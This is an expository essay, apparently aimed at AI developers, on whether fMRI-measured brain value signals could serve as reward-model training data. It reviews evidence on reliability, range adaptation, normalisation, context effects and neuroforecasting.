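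The Stroop test is a real example. People name the ink colour of printed words, and they slow down when the word "red" appears in blue ink. This slowdown is one of the most dependable effects in psychology, but Elliott and colleagues cite an average ICC of only 0.45 for the size of the slowdown. Experimenters design such tasks to produce the same effect in everyone, so people differ little from one another, which lowers the ICC.

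A low ICC can mean that the measurement is noisy, which would hurt a reward model, or that readers are alike, which wouldn't.

### Reward responses on different days

Elliott and colleagues pooled 90 small experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total. Their main result, an average ICC of 0.397, comes from the 77 experiments that reported every ICC they had calculated. The other 13 reported only the ICCs that passed some threshold, and those averaged 0.705. Regions in the cortex were more reliable than deeper ones, which is mildly encouraging for the vmPFC. The team also analysed two newer datasets, in which 65 people repeated their scans a few months later. In the regions that each task was meant to activate, the ICC averaged 0.25 in one dataset and 0.31 in the other. MRI itself can be very repeatable, since average cortical thickness in the same people had an ICC above 0.9.

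The meta-analysis left out studies that calculated reliability within individuals. Its results are a reason for concern about noise, but they provide little evidence of how well a scan would rank answers for one reader.

Results for reward tasks alone are often worse. In *Accounting for Dynamic Fluctuations across Time when Examining fMRI Test-Retest Reliability* (2015), Chase, Fournier and colleagues scanned 37 healthy adults twice, a week apart, as part of the EMBARC depression study. The participants guessed whether a hidden card was above or below five, saw an arrow that showed whether they could win or lose, and then saw the outcome. In the right ventral striatum, the ICC was 0.20 for the response to the expected reward and 0.01 for the response to the prediction error.

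In *Precision Imaging for Intraindividual Investigation of the Reward Response*, Mattoni, Wang and colleagues (2025) scanned four people about twice a week and obtained 44 usable sessions. In one task the participants pressed a button quickly to win $3, and in the other they guessed cards for money. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was between 0.07 and 0.15 for the button task and between about 0 and 0.36 for the card task. The higher values came from comparing activity across the whole brain with a known pattern of reward activity, instead of averaging over the ventral striatum. Four people are too few to show much about how people differ, but Mattoni and colleagues also cite an analysis of several large studies that found an ICC below 0.10 for the nucleus accumbens in the button task.

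Some studies have found higher reliability. In *Reliability in adolescent fMRI within two years* (Vetter, Steding and colleagues, 2017), 104 adolescents chose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later, at age 14 and again at 16. The ICC was 0.74 for the brain as a whole, but that includes visual and parietal areas with ICCs above 0.8. In the ventral striatum and the anterior cingulate cortex, which both contribute to this kind of choice, ICCs ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. That is respectable over two years of adolescence, since the ICC for the participants' impatience, calculated from their choices, was only 0.47.

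The highest test–retest reliability for the striatum comes from McDermott, Kirlic and colleagues (2021), in *Test–retest reliability of approach‐avoidance conflict decision‐making during functional magnetic resonance imaging*. Thirty adults repeated a task about 17 days later, and the striatum's response to unpleasant pictures and sounds had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.69. Although this was not a response to rewards, it suggests that the striatum's location doesn't rule out a repeatable measurement.

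Repeatability can also depend on how the scans are analysed. In *Bayesian deconvolution for computational cognitive modeling of fMRI data*, Howlett, Harlé and colleagues (2025) scanned 51 people with symptoms of anxiety or depression twice, about ten weeks apart. The striatum's response to a cue rose with the money at stake on that trial and fell with the money at stake on the previous one. This pattern fits a prediction error whose expectation updates after every trial. A standard comparison of trials with and without a possible gain had an ICC of 0.13. Howlett and colleagues then modelled the expectation and used the same scans to estimate how strongly each person's striatum responded to the prediction error. That estimate had an ICC of 0.47.

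The improvement may not be real, because most participants had therapy between the scans, and among the 18 who didn't, the two methods scored nearly the same (0.29 and 0.31). Still, if text works in the same way, a decent answer would score lower after a brilliant one than after a poor one.

### Noise or real change

A person's response may differ between two days because the scanner data are noisy or because the person has changed. Split-half reliability helps tell these apart. Researchers randomly divide the trials from one session into two halves and check whether the halves agree. Noise reduces the agreement, but a bad mood that lasts the whole session doesn't.

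*Behavioural and Neural Reliability of a Pavlovian‐to‐Instrumental Transfer Task* (Belanger, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared split-half and retest reliability in two groups. In one, 69 people, some recently detoxified from alcohol, repeated the task after about three weeks. In the other, 91 young men repeated it after three years. Participants collected "good" shells and rejected "bad" ones while the background showed pictures they had learned to associate with winning or losing money. For the ventral striatum's response to a single type of trial, split-half reliability was between 0.47 and 0.70, but retest reliability was only 0.25 to 0.33. This suggests that the participants' responses really changed between sessions, although people who are recovering from alcohol dependence or growing up are especially likely to change.

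The measure closest to value was much less reliable. It was how much brain activity rose when a picture's money value and the person's button-pressing rose together. In the ventral striatum, its split-half reliability was about zero and its retest reliability was at most 0.17. The behavioural version, how much the pictures changed the number of button presses, had a split-half reliability of at least 0.94. So people differed consistently in how strongly the pictures influenced them, but the scans did not capture those differences.

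Belanger and colleagues also got values near zero when they subtracted the response to one type of trial from the response to another, and they blame the subtraction. If two conditions are equally reliable and vary equally, then

reliability of the difference = (r − c) / (1 − c)

where r is the reliability of each condition and c is the correlation between them. With r = 0.7 and c = 0.6, the difference has a reliability of only 0.25. Subtraction removes what the two conditions share and keeps the noise from both.

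Reward models learn from the difference between two answers. Subtracting one neural response from another is less of a problem for ranking answers than for ranking people. Some people respond strongly to everything, and subtraction removes much of that tendency. A researcher ranking people needs to keep that information, but a developer comparing two answers for the same reader would want to remove it. The difference is still noisier than the response to either answer, because it combines the noise from both.

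### Mood and alertness

Mattoni and colleagues also argue that most of the variation in their data was real change. Scans with a strong ventral striatum response in one half of the trials tended to have a strong response in the other half too, with a split-half reliability of 0.61 for the button task and 0.48 for the card task. These figures describe how consistently the two halves ranked scans, not how well the signal would rank the things a person saw during a scan.

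The participants rated their mood and alertness at every session. Together these ratings explained an average of 10% of the variation in the ventral striatum's response in the button task and 9% in the card task. For the whole-brain pattern, the averages were 20% and 8%. The highest figure for any one participant was 31%, for the whole-brain pattern in the button task.

The lower figures may be due to chance. Each participant contributed at most 24 scans per task, and the analysis used three ratings as predictors. In an ordinary regression, three random predictors would explain about 13% of the variation in 24 observations (3 ÷ 23). Mattoni and colleagues also tried to change participants' mood directly by having them think about a happy memory while listening to soothing music. Mood rose by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, but the reward response did not change significantly across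 the group. Mood probably has some effect, but most of the change between sessions remains unexplained.

A simple equation shows how mood could affect a reward model:

response = a + b × value

If a good mood raises a, it raises the response to every answer equally, and the increase cancels out when a developer compares two answers from the same session. If it raises b, the gap between the answers grows but their order stays the same. Mattoni and colleagues measured gaps, such as the response to a possible $3 minus the response to a possible $0, so the changes they saw were more like changes in b. One attraction of a neural signal is that it might show how strongly someone prefers an answer. Changes in b would weaken that attraction, because a gap that doubles between sessions might only mean that the reader slept well.

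### The missing measurement

None of the reliability studies described here tested whether one person's vmPFC responses put individual items in the same order on two viewings, which is the most important test for a reward model. A researcher could test this with the same ICC formula, using answers in place of people. One person would read the same 100 answers in the scanner on two days. B would measure how much the responses differed between answers, and E would measure how much the response to each answer changed between days. The researcher could then compare the resulting ICC with how consistently people rate the same answers twice.

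### Seventy analyses of one dataset

Even a single set of scans can lead to different conclusions, because researchers have to make many choices when they turn raw images into results. They decide how to correct for head movement, how much to blur the images and how strict a statistical test to use. Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave the same data to 70 research teams. The data came from 108 people who accepted or rejected gambles with a 50% chance of winning one sum and a 50% chance of losing another. Each person played one of two versions, which differed in the range of gains and losses. The teams had to say whether the data supported nine hypotheses, including these:

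| Hypothesis | Teams that said yes, first version | Teams that said yes, second version |
|---|---|---|
| vmPFC activity rises with the possible gain | 37% | 21% |
| vmPFC activity falls as the possible loss grows | 84% | 33% |
| Ventral striatum activity rises with the possible gain | 23% | 33% |

No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For most of these hypotheses, whether a reader thought the region tracks value would have depended on which team wrote the paper.

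Most teams had similar maps of brain activity before they applied a cut-off for significance, and some pairs with very similar maps still gave opposite answers. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the maps, the result supported three of the four vmPFC hypotheses, including the one that only 21% of teams had accepted. The signal seems to exist, but it is weak enough for ordinary choices of method to hide it.

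More seriously, seven teams' maps for gains in the first version ran opposite to the majority's. Four of these teams had not properly separated the effect of a larger gain from the brain's general response to the task, which tends to lower activity in value regions. The same mistake could cause a reward model to score the worst answers highest.

These teams had no way to check their answers, but a developer could try many methods and keep the one that best predicted people's choices on new items. That would catch a reversed signal. But the choice of method would then depend on behaviour, so this check would help least when the developer distrusts what people choose.

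### Averaging repeated measurements

The standard remedy for a noisy measurement is to repeat it and take the average. If a single measurement has reliability ρ, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of n measurements:

reliability of the average = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A reliability of 0.15 means 15% of the variation is stable and 85% is not. Averaging n measurements keeps the stable part and divides the rest by n. With 23 measurements, the unstable part shrinks from 0.85 to about 0.037, and the reliability rises to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.037) = 0.8, which Elliott and colleagues give as the recommended minimum for clinical use. If a single measurement has a reliability of 0.4, averaging six is enough to reach 0.8. The figures of 0.15 and 0.4 describe how reliably a measurement ranks people, so they only illustrate how many times one person might have to read an answer.

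The formula assumes that every repeat measures the same thing and that the errors are independent. Real data may not meet these assumptions. In the study by Mattoni and colleagues, split-half reliability stopped improving at around 25 rewarded trials. But if it was about 0.6 by then, the formula would predict a rise to 0.75 with twice as many trials.

The first assumption is hard to defend for text, because people respond differently when they reread something. A joke is less funny the second time, and an explanation can teach someone a fact only once, so by the tenth reading the scanner would mostly be recording boredom.

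Chase and colleagues found that the brain's response to even a simple card game changes with repetition. In the first session, the ventral striatum responded to prediction errors when the outcome appeared. A week later, with the same sequence of trials, that response had shrunk and was no longer significant, while a response to the arrow shown before the outcome had become detectable. Theories of reward learning predict this shift, because a person who has learned what a cue means reacts to the cue and is less surprised by the outcome. However, the increase in the response to the arrow was not itself significant, so the evidence for that part of the shift is weaker.

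Such changes can leave the ICC unaffected. In the same study, the visual cortex responded clearly while people waited for the outcome in the first session, but not detectably in the second. Its ICC was still 0.52 on the left side and 0.36 on the right, because the formula excludes declines shared by everyone.

Mattoni and colleagues, however, saw no systematic decline over as many as 12 sessions. Their participants were playing for money, and each win was uncertain and worth as much as the last. The result may not apply to people rereading an answer, because they already know how it ends.

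A developer could avoid rereading by measuring 23 people once each, but this would give the group's average valuation and treat real differences in taste as noise. The developer could instead have each person read many different answers once. The reward model would then average out the noise across similar answers, as it already does with inconsistent ratings, so no single measurement would have to be very reliable. This works only if the errors don't favour one kind of answer. A reader who grows sleepy in the scanner may respond less to the last answers, so the developer would have to shuffle the order for every reader.

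## Does the signal mean the same thing across situations and people?

A developer who trains a reward model on brain signals has to combine recordings from many sessions and readers. That works only if a signal of a given size represents the same value in all of them. Recordings from single neurons show that it often doesn't, because many value neurons rescale their responses to suit the options available. The same answer could therefore produce a strong signal in one session and a weak one in another.

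### Range adaptation

Neurons have a maximum firing rate, so if one fixed scale had to cover both sandwiches and houses, all sandwiches would produce almost the same response. In 2009, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa reported that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys adjust their scale to the range of values on offer, which researchers call range adaptation. Louie and Glimcher describe this adaptation in *Efficient coding and the neural representation of value*. If a juice ranges in value from 0 to 2 in one session and from 0 to 10 in another, the best offer produces roughly the same firing rate in both, so an extra unit of value raises the rate much less in the wider session.

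If adaptation is complete and the values run from 0 to R, then

signal = V / R

where V is the value of the option and 1 is the neuron's maximum response. Suppose a reader sees answers worth 0 to 10 in one session and answers worth 0 to 20 in another. An answer worth 6 in the first session gives a signal of 0.6. A better answer, worth 10, gives only 0.5 in the second. A reward model fitted to the raw signals would rank them the wrong way round.

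Partial adaptation would do less damage. *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys* reports that orbitofrontal neurons rescaled only part of the way. If the effective range were halfway between the session's own range and a long-run range of 20, the signals for the two answers would be 6/15 = 0.4 and 10/20 = 0.5. They would rank the answers correctly, but the better answer would look only 25% better when it is really 67% better.

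The neurons seem to adapt to recent history rather than to the current choice. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2008), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, found that a neuron's response to one juice did not depend on which other juice the monkey was offered. An earlier experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz seemed to contradict this, because 40 of 65 reward-sensitive neurons responded differently to a reward depending on the alternative. Louie and Glimcher suggest that the order of the trials explains the difference. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad mixed the pairs of juices at random, so every trial had a similar history, whereas Tremblay and Schultz used one pair of rewards throughout each block. A developer could therefore reduce the effect of recent history by shuffling strong and weak answers together, so that every session covers a similar range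 of quality.

### Choices that stay the same

If monkeys chose by comparing raw firing rates, range adaptation would distort their preferences. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which offers of juice A run from 0 to 2 drops and offers of juice B from 0 to 5. One drop of A and 2.5 drops of B each produce half the maximum response, so the monkey should be indifferent between them. If the offers of B ran up to 10 drops instead, it would take 5 drops of B to produce half the maximum response, so one drop of A should be worth twice as much B as before.

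Rustichini and colleagues tested this prediction in 220 sessions by halving or doubling the range of one juice partway through. The exchange rate between the juices should have changed by a factor of 2, but the average ratio was 1.006, essentially no change. They conclude that a later stage of the decision circuit corrects for the adaptation, and suggest that the connections from the value neurons strengthen or weaken to match the range.

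This is reassuring about monkeys but a problem for anyone who wants to train on the signal. A scanner measures activity, not the strength of connections, so a decoder might receive the rescaled signal without the correction. A developer who knew the range could undo the rescaling by multiplying by it (0.6 × 10 = 6 and 0.5 × 20 = 10). But the range consists of the reader's own values, which the developer is trying to measure. Bids or ratings could supply an estimate, but the method would then depend on behaviour again.

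Range adaptation also has an advantage, which is that a steeper response makes close offers easier to tell apart. Rustichini and colleagues prove that, for neurons with a linear response, this maximises the value an animal can expect from its choices. Close answers should likewise be easier to tell apart in a scanner if its noise stays constant. Two answers that differ in value by 1 produce a signal gap of 0.1 in a session where values range from 0 to 10, but only 0.05 where they range from 0 to 20. If a developer mainly wants to know which of two good answers is better, it may help to fill a session with answers of similar quality and give up on comparing that session with others.

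### Range adaptation in human scans

Cox (2014), in *BOLD Subjective Value Signals Exhibit Robust Range Adaptation*, looked for the same effect in people (BOLD is the blood-oxygen signal that fMRI records). Participants chose between a fixed payment now and various later payments, whose subjective values covered a narrow range in one condition and a wide range in the other. Throughout the value network, brain activity rose more steeply with value in the narrow condition, but the change in slope was significant only in the ventral striatum and the posterior cingulate cortex, not in the vmPFC. As adaptation predicts, no region had a reliably larger spread of activity in the wide condition, although noise could also hide one.

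So range adaptation probably affects the signals a developer would record, though there is some doubt about the region that matters most. It may also operate separately for different kinds of reward. Rustichini and colleagues note that each group of neurons adapts to the range of its own juice. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* reports that taste in the mouth and warmth on the hand produced responses in the human orbitofrontal cortex that were scaled to the same range. According to the review, this scaling is useful for choosing between rewards. But if poems and recipes each had their own scale, the best of some mediocre recipes could produce the same signal as the best of some superb poems.

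### Divisive normalisation

Range adaptation depends on what someone has encountered recently. Divisive normalisation depends on what else is available at that moment. In the simplest version, the response to option i is

V_i / (s + sum of all V_j)

The sum covers every option on offer, including option i, and the constant s determines how quickly the response levels off as values rise. *Adaptive neural coding* (Louie, Glimcher and Webb, 2015) gives a fuller version with a maximum firing rate and a term for spontaneous activity. The idea comes from research on vision, where a neuron's response to one part of a scene weakens when the surroundings are bright or busy.

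Louie and Glimcher describe the main experiment on value, in which researchers recorded neurons in a parietal area of the monkey brain that helps direct eye movements. The monkeys saw one, two or three targets worth different amounts of water. A neuron responded less to its own target when the other targets were worth more, even though the value of its own target hadn't changed. The formula fitted the data better than a simple share of total value or a simple difference between values.

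With s = 1, it gives these responses to options worth 12, 6 and 3:

| Options on offer | Response to the 12 | Response to the 6 | Response to the 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 3 | | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 12 and 6 | 0.63 | 0.32 | |
| 12, 6 and 3 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

The responses are in the correct order within each row but may not be across rows, since the 6 in the top row gets a stronger response than the 12 in the bottom row. The size of the gap between responses is also unreliable. The 6 is always 3 better than the 3, but the difference between their responses falls from 0.30 to 0.14 when the 12 is added. A developer who showed readers two answers side by side could still learn which they preferred, but not by how much.

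It isn't clear that divisive normalisation happens in the regions a developer would record from. Louie and colleagues say that value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex seem unaffected by the options currently available. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* found divisive normalisation in one part of that region in monkeys, but it depended on whether the animals could choose freely. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* calls the neural evidence from the brain's valuation system scant, and found that the formula poorly explained how people learn values. A reviewer of that study objected that the theory is about the moment of choice and predicts little when people have only two options. On balance, range adaptation is the better-established problem for a signal from value regions.

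### A disputed effect on human choices

Divisive normalisation predicts that a more valuable third option will bring the neural responses to the other two closer together, so noise should make those two easier to confuse. In 2013, Louie, Khaw and Glimcher reported that both people and monkeys chose less accurately between the better two options as the third became more valuable.

Gluth, Kern and colleagues (2020), in *Value-based attention but not divisive normalization influences decisions with multiple alternatives*, tried to repeat the human result, after registering their plan and consulting the original team. In more than 100 participants, the value of the third option had no effect on how accurately people chose between the other two, but it did slow them down. The original study had found an effect on choices and none on response times. Eye tracking showed that people kept looking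 at the third option for longer when it was valuable, so Gluth and colleagues attribute the slowing to attention. Summerfield and Dumbalska, in *How does value distract?*, call the failure to replicate convincing, but say the attention explanation doesn't fit the monkeys, which responded about ten times faster than the people and were even more prone to the effect.

Webb, Glimcher and Louie replied that normalisation does influence such choices. In response, Gluth's team fitted the normalisation model to each participant separately. In the eye-tracking experiment, very few people had an estimate in the direction the theory requires.

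Other researchers had reported that a valuable distractor makes choices more accurate, but *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making* could not replicate that either. *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* reanalysed the same data along with data from two other sites, and found both the helpful and the harmful effect in all three datasets. Each effect was stronger for some combinations of values, so averaging over all trials could hide both. Brain stimulation provides some causal evidence. *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making* reports that interfering with part of the parietal cortex disrupted the harmful effect. The same paper also says that researchers still disagree about whether distractors generally help or hurt.

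The failed replications shouldn't reassure a developer much, because they concern choices, and the juice experiments show that neurons can rescale while choices stay the same. The attention account would also be a problem, because shifting someone's attention changes activity in value regions.

### Prices and other labels

Information about an option can alter the signal even when the option doesn't change. In 2008, Hilke Plassmann and colleagues scanned 20 people as they sipped three wines presented as five, each with a different price. Two wines appeared twice, one at $5 and $45 and the other at $10 and $90. People rated the same wine as more pleasant at the higher price, and activity rose in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the vmPFC. The researchers found no such effect in the brain's primary taste areas. When the participants later tasted the wines without prices,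 the difference in ratings disappeared.

Later work supports the basic finding. In 2017, Liane Schmidt, Plassmann and colleagues gave 30 people identical wine labelled €3, €6 or €18. Ratings again rose with price, and activity in the value regions statistically accounted for part of the rise. The effect was larger in people whose value regions responded more strongly to winning money. In a 2021 field experiment in Basel, without scanners, raising the stated price of a cheap wine made it more pleasant to drinkers, but lowering the stated price of an expensive one made no detectable difference.

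The brain signal was wrong as a measure of the wine, because the wine had not changed. But if the price tag made people enjoy the sip more, the signal correctly measured their enjoyment.

Some labels also contain real information. In a 2005 experiment by Ivan de Araujo and colleagues, people smelled the same odour labelled as "cheddar cheese" or "body odor", and both their ratings and their brain responses were more favourable with the cheese label. This wasn't a mistake, since the label changed what they thought they were smelling. A reader likewise has good reason to value medical advice more if a doctor wrote it. A developer can hide the author's name or the maker of the AI system, but not a label inside the text, such as "as any specialist will tell you". In the wine experiments, ratings and brain activity rose together, so switching from ratings to brain signals would not remove this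 bias.

### Hunger and satiety

Bodily state changes the signal for a better reason. In Pastor-Bernier and colleagues' monkeys, orbitofrontal responses shifted as the animals tired of some rewards, and the effect can be very specific. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* describes a neuron that stopped responding to glucose once a monkey had drunk its fill, but still responded almost as strongly as before to blackcurrant juice. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* suggests that this kind of satiety evolved because it makes animals switch between foods and so get a wider range of nutrients. In a 2003 brain-scanning study, Morten Kringelbach and colleagues found that people's orbitofrontal response to chocolate milk or tomato juice also fell after they had drunk a lot of it, as did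 their ratings of its pleasantness.

Here the value itself changed, since another glass of chocolate milk is worth little to someone who has just had several. A signal that did not reflect this change would be a worse measure of subjective value.

The signal can still mislead a reward model, because people often use advice later, in a different state. In a 1998 experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Those who were hungry when they chose were more likely to pick something unhealthy, even if the snack was due to arrive after lunch. A hungry reader's response to a meal plan may likewise be a poor guide to the plan's value next week. Satiety might also affect responses to text, so that the fifth joke in a row produces a weaker signal than it would if read first. Like changes in mood, these effects average out if each kind of answer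 reaches readers in a fair mix of states, but they don't if, for example, a laboratory tests all its recipes just before lunch.

### Comparing one reader with another

Developers usually want a reward model that reflects many people. Suppose Mara's signal is 2 for answer A and 1 for answer B, while Joel's is 3 for A and 7 for B. Averaging gives 2.5 for A and 4 for B, so B wins. Joel decides the result because his signals differ by 4 and Mara's by 1. He may care four times as much as Mara does, or his blood vessels may respond four times as strongly.

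The same neural activity can produce fMRI signals of different sizes in different people. The size depends on how readily a person's blood vessels widen, how much blood flows at rest and whether a large vein lies nearby. Age also affects the signal, as does a cup of coffee, which reduces blood flow in the brain. Researchers can partly correct for these differences by scanning people while they hold their breath. This raises the carbon dioxide in the blood and widens the vessels without much change in neural activity, so it shows how strongly each person's vessels respond. EEG and fNIRS avoid some of these problems, but their signals also depend on the thickness of the skull and the folding of the cortex beneath the sensor.

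Even perfect recordings of neurons would not show whether a signal means the same thing in two people. Louie and Glimcher point out that firing rates of 10, 20 and 30 for three options would lead to the same preferences as rates of 50, 100 and 150, so choices can't show whether a rate of 50 means the same in both people. Neurons also adapt to the range of values they encounter. If Mara has seen only dull answers and Joel only brilliant ones, the best answer in each session could produce the maximum response in both brains. Cox notes that this adaptation affects how researchers should interpret signals from different individuals. A decoder trained on one group of people may work on another, which would show that their brains have similar patterns but not that equal scores mean equal value.

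Economists have long argued about a version of this problem. In 1932, Lionel Robbins argued that science has no way to test whether one person gets more satisfaction from something than another does. In standard utility theory, replacing a person's utility u with a + bu, for any positive b, predicts the same choices. The theory therefore doesn't determine how many units of one person's utility equal one unit of another's. Comparing what people would pay gives an answer, but a questionable one, since a rich person may outbid a poor person who wants the item more.

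Measuring a brain signal in physical units does not show that the same amount of activity means the same amount of value in two people. Researchers would need independent evidence for that, and neither choices nor scans provide it. A developer who combines people's signals therefore has to choose how to scale them against each other, which is partly an ethical decision about how much each person's preferences should count.

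Pairwise ratings involve the same decision, though it is easier to overlook. If Mara and Joel each click once, their clicks count equally, however strongly each of them feels.

### What the remedies lose

The simplest remedy is to compare answers only within one session and one reader. Range adaptation and divisive normalisation should not reverse the order of two answers that a reader sees together, and differences in anatomy between readers no longer affect that order. But this comparison mostly recovers the order, which a click already shows. The size of the gap still depends on the session's range, the other options and the reader's blood vessels, so the signal is a much less reliable measure of strength of feeling.

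A developer could preserve more by including the same reference answer, or anchor, in every session and dividing the other signals by the anchor's signal. In the earlier example, an anchor worth 5 gives 0.5 in the 0–10 session and 0.25 in the 0–20 session. The answer worth 6 then scores 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 and the answer worth 10 scores 0.5 / 0.25 = 2, which restores both the order and the proportions. This also works for the simple form of divisive normalisation if the anchor is one of the options in every set, because all the options in a set have the same denominator.

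The developer must measure the anchor precisely, because if noise makes its signal 20% too low, every other score in the session comes out 25% too high. The anchor must also keep its value, and an answer probably won't after someone has read it ten times. If the baseline shifts between sessions as well as the slope, the developer needs at least two anchors. Comparing people with this method works only if the anchor is worth the same to everyone. Ten dollars is worth more to a student than to a millionaire, and no scan can identify an item that everyone values equally.

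The developer could instead normalise each person's signals by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation. Mara's signals become +1 for A and −1 for B, Joel's become −1 and +1, and the answers tie. This removes differences in blood flow, but also any real difference in how much the two of them care. A reader who finds two answers almost equally good counts as much as one who finds the first delightful and the second offensive. Normalising can also erase differences in quality, because a reader who saw only excellent answers has the same average score, 0, as a reader who saw only poor ones. Assigning answers at random would reduce the second problem but not the first.

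### Ratings shift too

Ratings also depend on context, so these problems count against brain signals only if ratings are steadier. Psychologists have known since at least the 1960s, when Allen Parducci studied the effect, that how people use a rating scale depends on the range of things they are judging. In *Normalized value coding explains dynamic adaptation in the human valuation process*, Khaw, Glimcher and Louie found that people valued the same items less after a run of valuable ones. *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior* reports that monkeys' choices can also adapt to recent rewards. Sripada argues that such effects are compatible with a common currency, but they would distort a reward model's training data either way.

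A fair test would show readers the same answers in two contexts, such as after a run of poor answers and after a run of excellent ones, and record ratings and brain signals in both. The two measures have different units, so the comparison needs a ratio:

context shift = change in the score of the same answer between contexts / gap between a good and a bad answer within one context

Suppose an answer's rating falls from 7 to 6 between contexts, while good and bad answers differ by 4 within a context. The shift is 0.25 of that gap. If the brain signal for the same answer falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the gap within a context is 0.4, the shift is 0.75 of the gap, so the ratings are steadier. It would be important to test both numerical ratings and pairwise choices, because a reader who picks between two answers doesn't have to remember what a 7 meant an hour ago.

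None of the studies described here ran this test on text. The closest evidence is from the monkeys, whose choice between two juices resembles a pairwise rating. When the range of offers changed, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex rescaled their responses, but the relative value of the two juices to the monkeys stayed within 1% on average. If people respond to text in a similar way, a neural signal has a better chance of improving on scores out of ten than on pairwise choices.

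## Do brain signals predict behaviour better than what people say?

Ratings predict what one person will choose much better than brain scans do. But scans of a few dozen people have sometimes predicted what a large crowd will do better than those same people's ratings and choices. The crowd results are the best evidence that a brain recording can contain useful information that ratings leave out.

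### Predicting one person's choices

In *Neural Predictors of Purchases* (2007), Knutson, Rick and colleagues gave 26 people $20 to spend in each of two scanning sessions and offered them 80 products in total. Participants saw each product for four seconds, then its price for four more, and then chose whether to buy it. One choice per session was real. When participants went on to buy a product, their nucleus accumbens was more active while they looked at it, and their medial prefrontal cortex (mPFC, the inner surface of the frontal lobes, which includes the vmPFC) was more active once they saw the price. Their right insula, which also responds to the prospect of pain, was less active.

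A model using these three signals predicted purchases with 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. After the scan, participants rated how much they wanted each product and said what they would pay for it, and these answers predicted purchases much better. On pseudo-R², a measure of fit where higher is better and 1 is perfect, the answers scored 0.528 and brain activity scored 0.105. Combining them raised the score only slightly, to 0.533. Participants also saw every product twice, and predicting that they would repeat their first choice would have been right about 93% of the time.

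Later papers sometimes get this result backwards. *Implicit IAT Measures and Neurophysiological fNIRS Markers in Response to High-Engagement Advertising* describes the experiment as showing that activity in these regions "could predict purchase choices more accurately than subjective ratings alone", but only the model that combined brain activity with the ratings was more accurate than the ratings alone.

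Knutson's participants knew they were about to choose. In a 2011 study, Ifat Levy and colleagues had 12 people look at consumer goods in the scanner and choose between pairs of them afterwards. Activity in the striatum and mPFC while they looked predicted their later choices better than chance. Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, showed people pictures of 100 snacks and then, without warning, asked them to choose between 50 pairs. They trained a separate model for each person on 48 pairs and tested it on the other two, repeating this with different pairs left out. The models beat guessing for just over half the participants, and their average accuracy for that group was 68.2%. If the other participants' models performed at chance, the average for everyone would be about 60%. Smith and colleagues did not test whether adding the scans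 to people's ratings improved the predictions.

The signal may also depend on what people are thinking about. In *Common neural value representations of hedonic and utilitarian products*, participants bid on books in one task and counted the people and lines of text on the same books' covers in another. The study detected a shared value signal for pleasurable and practical books during the bidding, but not during the counting. A rater checking an answer for spelling mistakes might not produce a useful value signal either.

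Two more recent experiments also compared scans with ratings. In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned people as they decided whether to give money to documentary films. In *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal*, Kislov, Shestakova and colleagues (2023) did the same with restaurant dishes.

| Experiment | What the model predicted | Brain activity alone | Ratings alone | Both |
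|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knutson and colleagues | Each purchase (pseudo-R²) | 0.105 | 0.528 | 0.533 |
| Genevsky and colleagues, 2017 | Each decision to fund a film (accuracy; chance is 50%) | 57.8% | 86.4% | 85.7% |
| Kislov and colleagues | How many participants chose each dish (share of variation explained) | About 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The comparison somewhat favours the ratings, because participants in all three experiments gave them after they had chosen. Someone who has just agreed to fund a film may rate it highly to be consistent. But the gap is so large that this probably explains only part of it. A developer who wants to know which of two answers a particular reader would pick would do better to ask the reader than to scan their brain.

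### Forecasting what crowds do

Neuroforecasting uses brain activity from a small group to forecast the behaviour of a different, usually much larger group. Researchers average the scanned group's brain responses to each song, advert or film, then check whether the items with stronger responses did better in the outside world.

Gregory Berns and Sara Moore published an early example in 2012. Berns had scanned 27 adolescents listening to songs by little-known artists, originally to study how a song's popularity influences teenagers' taste. Over the next three years, the songs that had produced more activity in the ventral striatum sold more copies. The teenagers' own ratings did not predict sales.

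In the same year, Emily Falk and colleagues showed about 30 smokers three television campaigns for a telephone line that helps people quit. Ranking the campaigns by activity in part of the smokers' mPFC gave the same order as ranking them by the rise in calls that followed each one, while the smokers' own predictions did not. This is weak evidence by itself, since a random ordering of three campaigns would be right one time in six. A larger study, *Functional Brain Imaging Predicts Public Health Campaign Success* (2015), scanned 50 smokers and compared their mPFC activity with the public's response to the same messages in 400,000 emails. The brain activity added predictive information to the smokers' ratings but did not replace them.

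In a 2015 study, Alexander Genevsky and Brian Knutson scanned 28 people as they read requests for small loans from a lending website. Activity in the nucleus accumbens forecast which requests succeeded online, even after the researchers accounted for the participants' own decisions to lend. But the participants' reports of how pleasantly excited they felt also forecast success, so a developer might get some of the benefit of a scan by asking raters how they feel.

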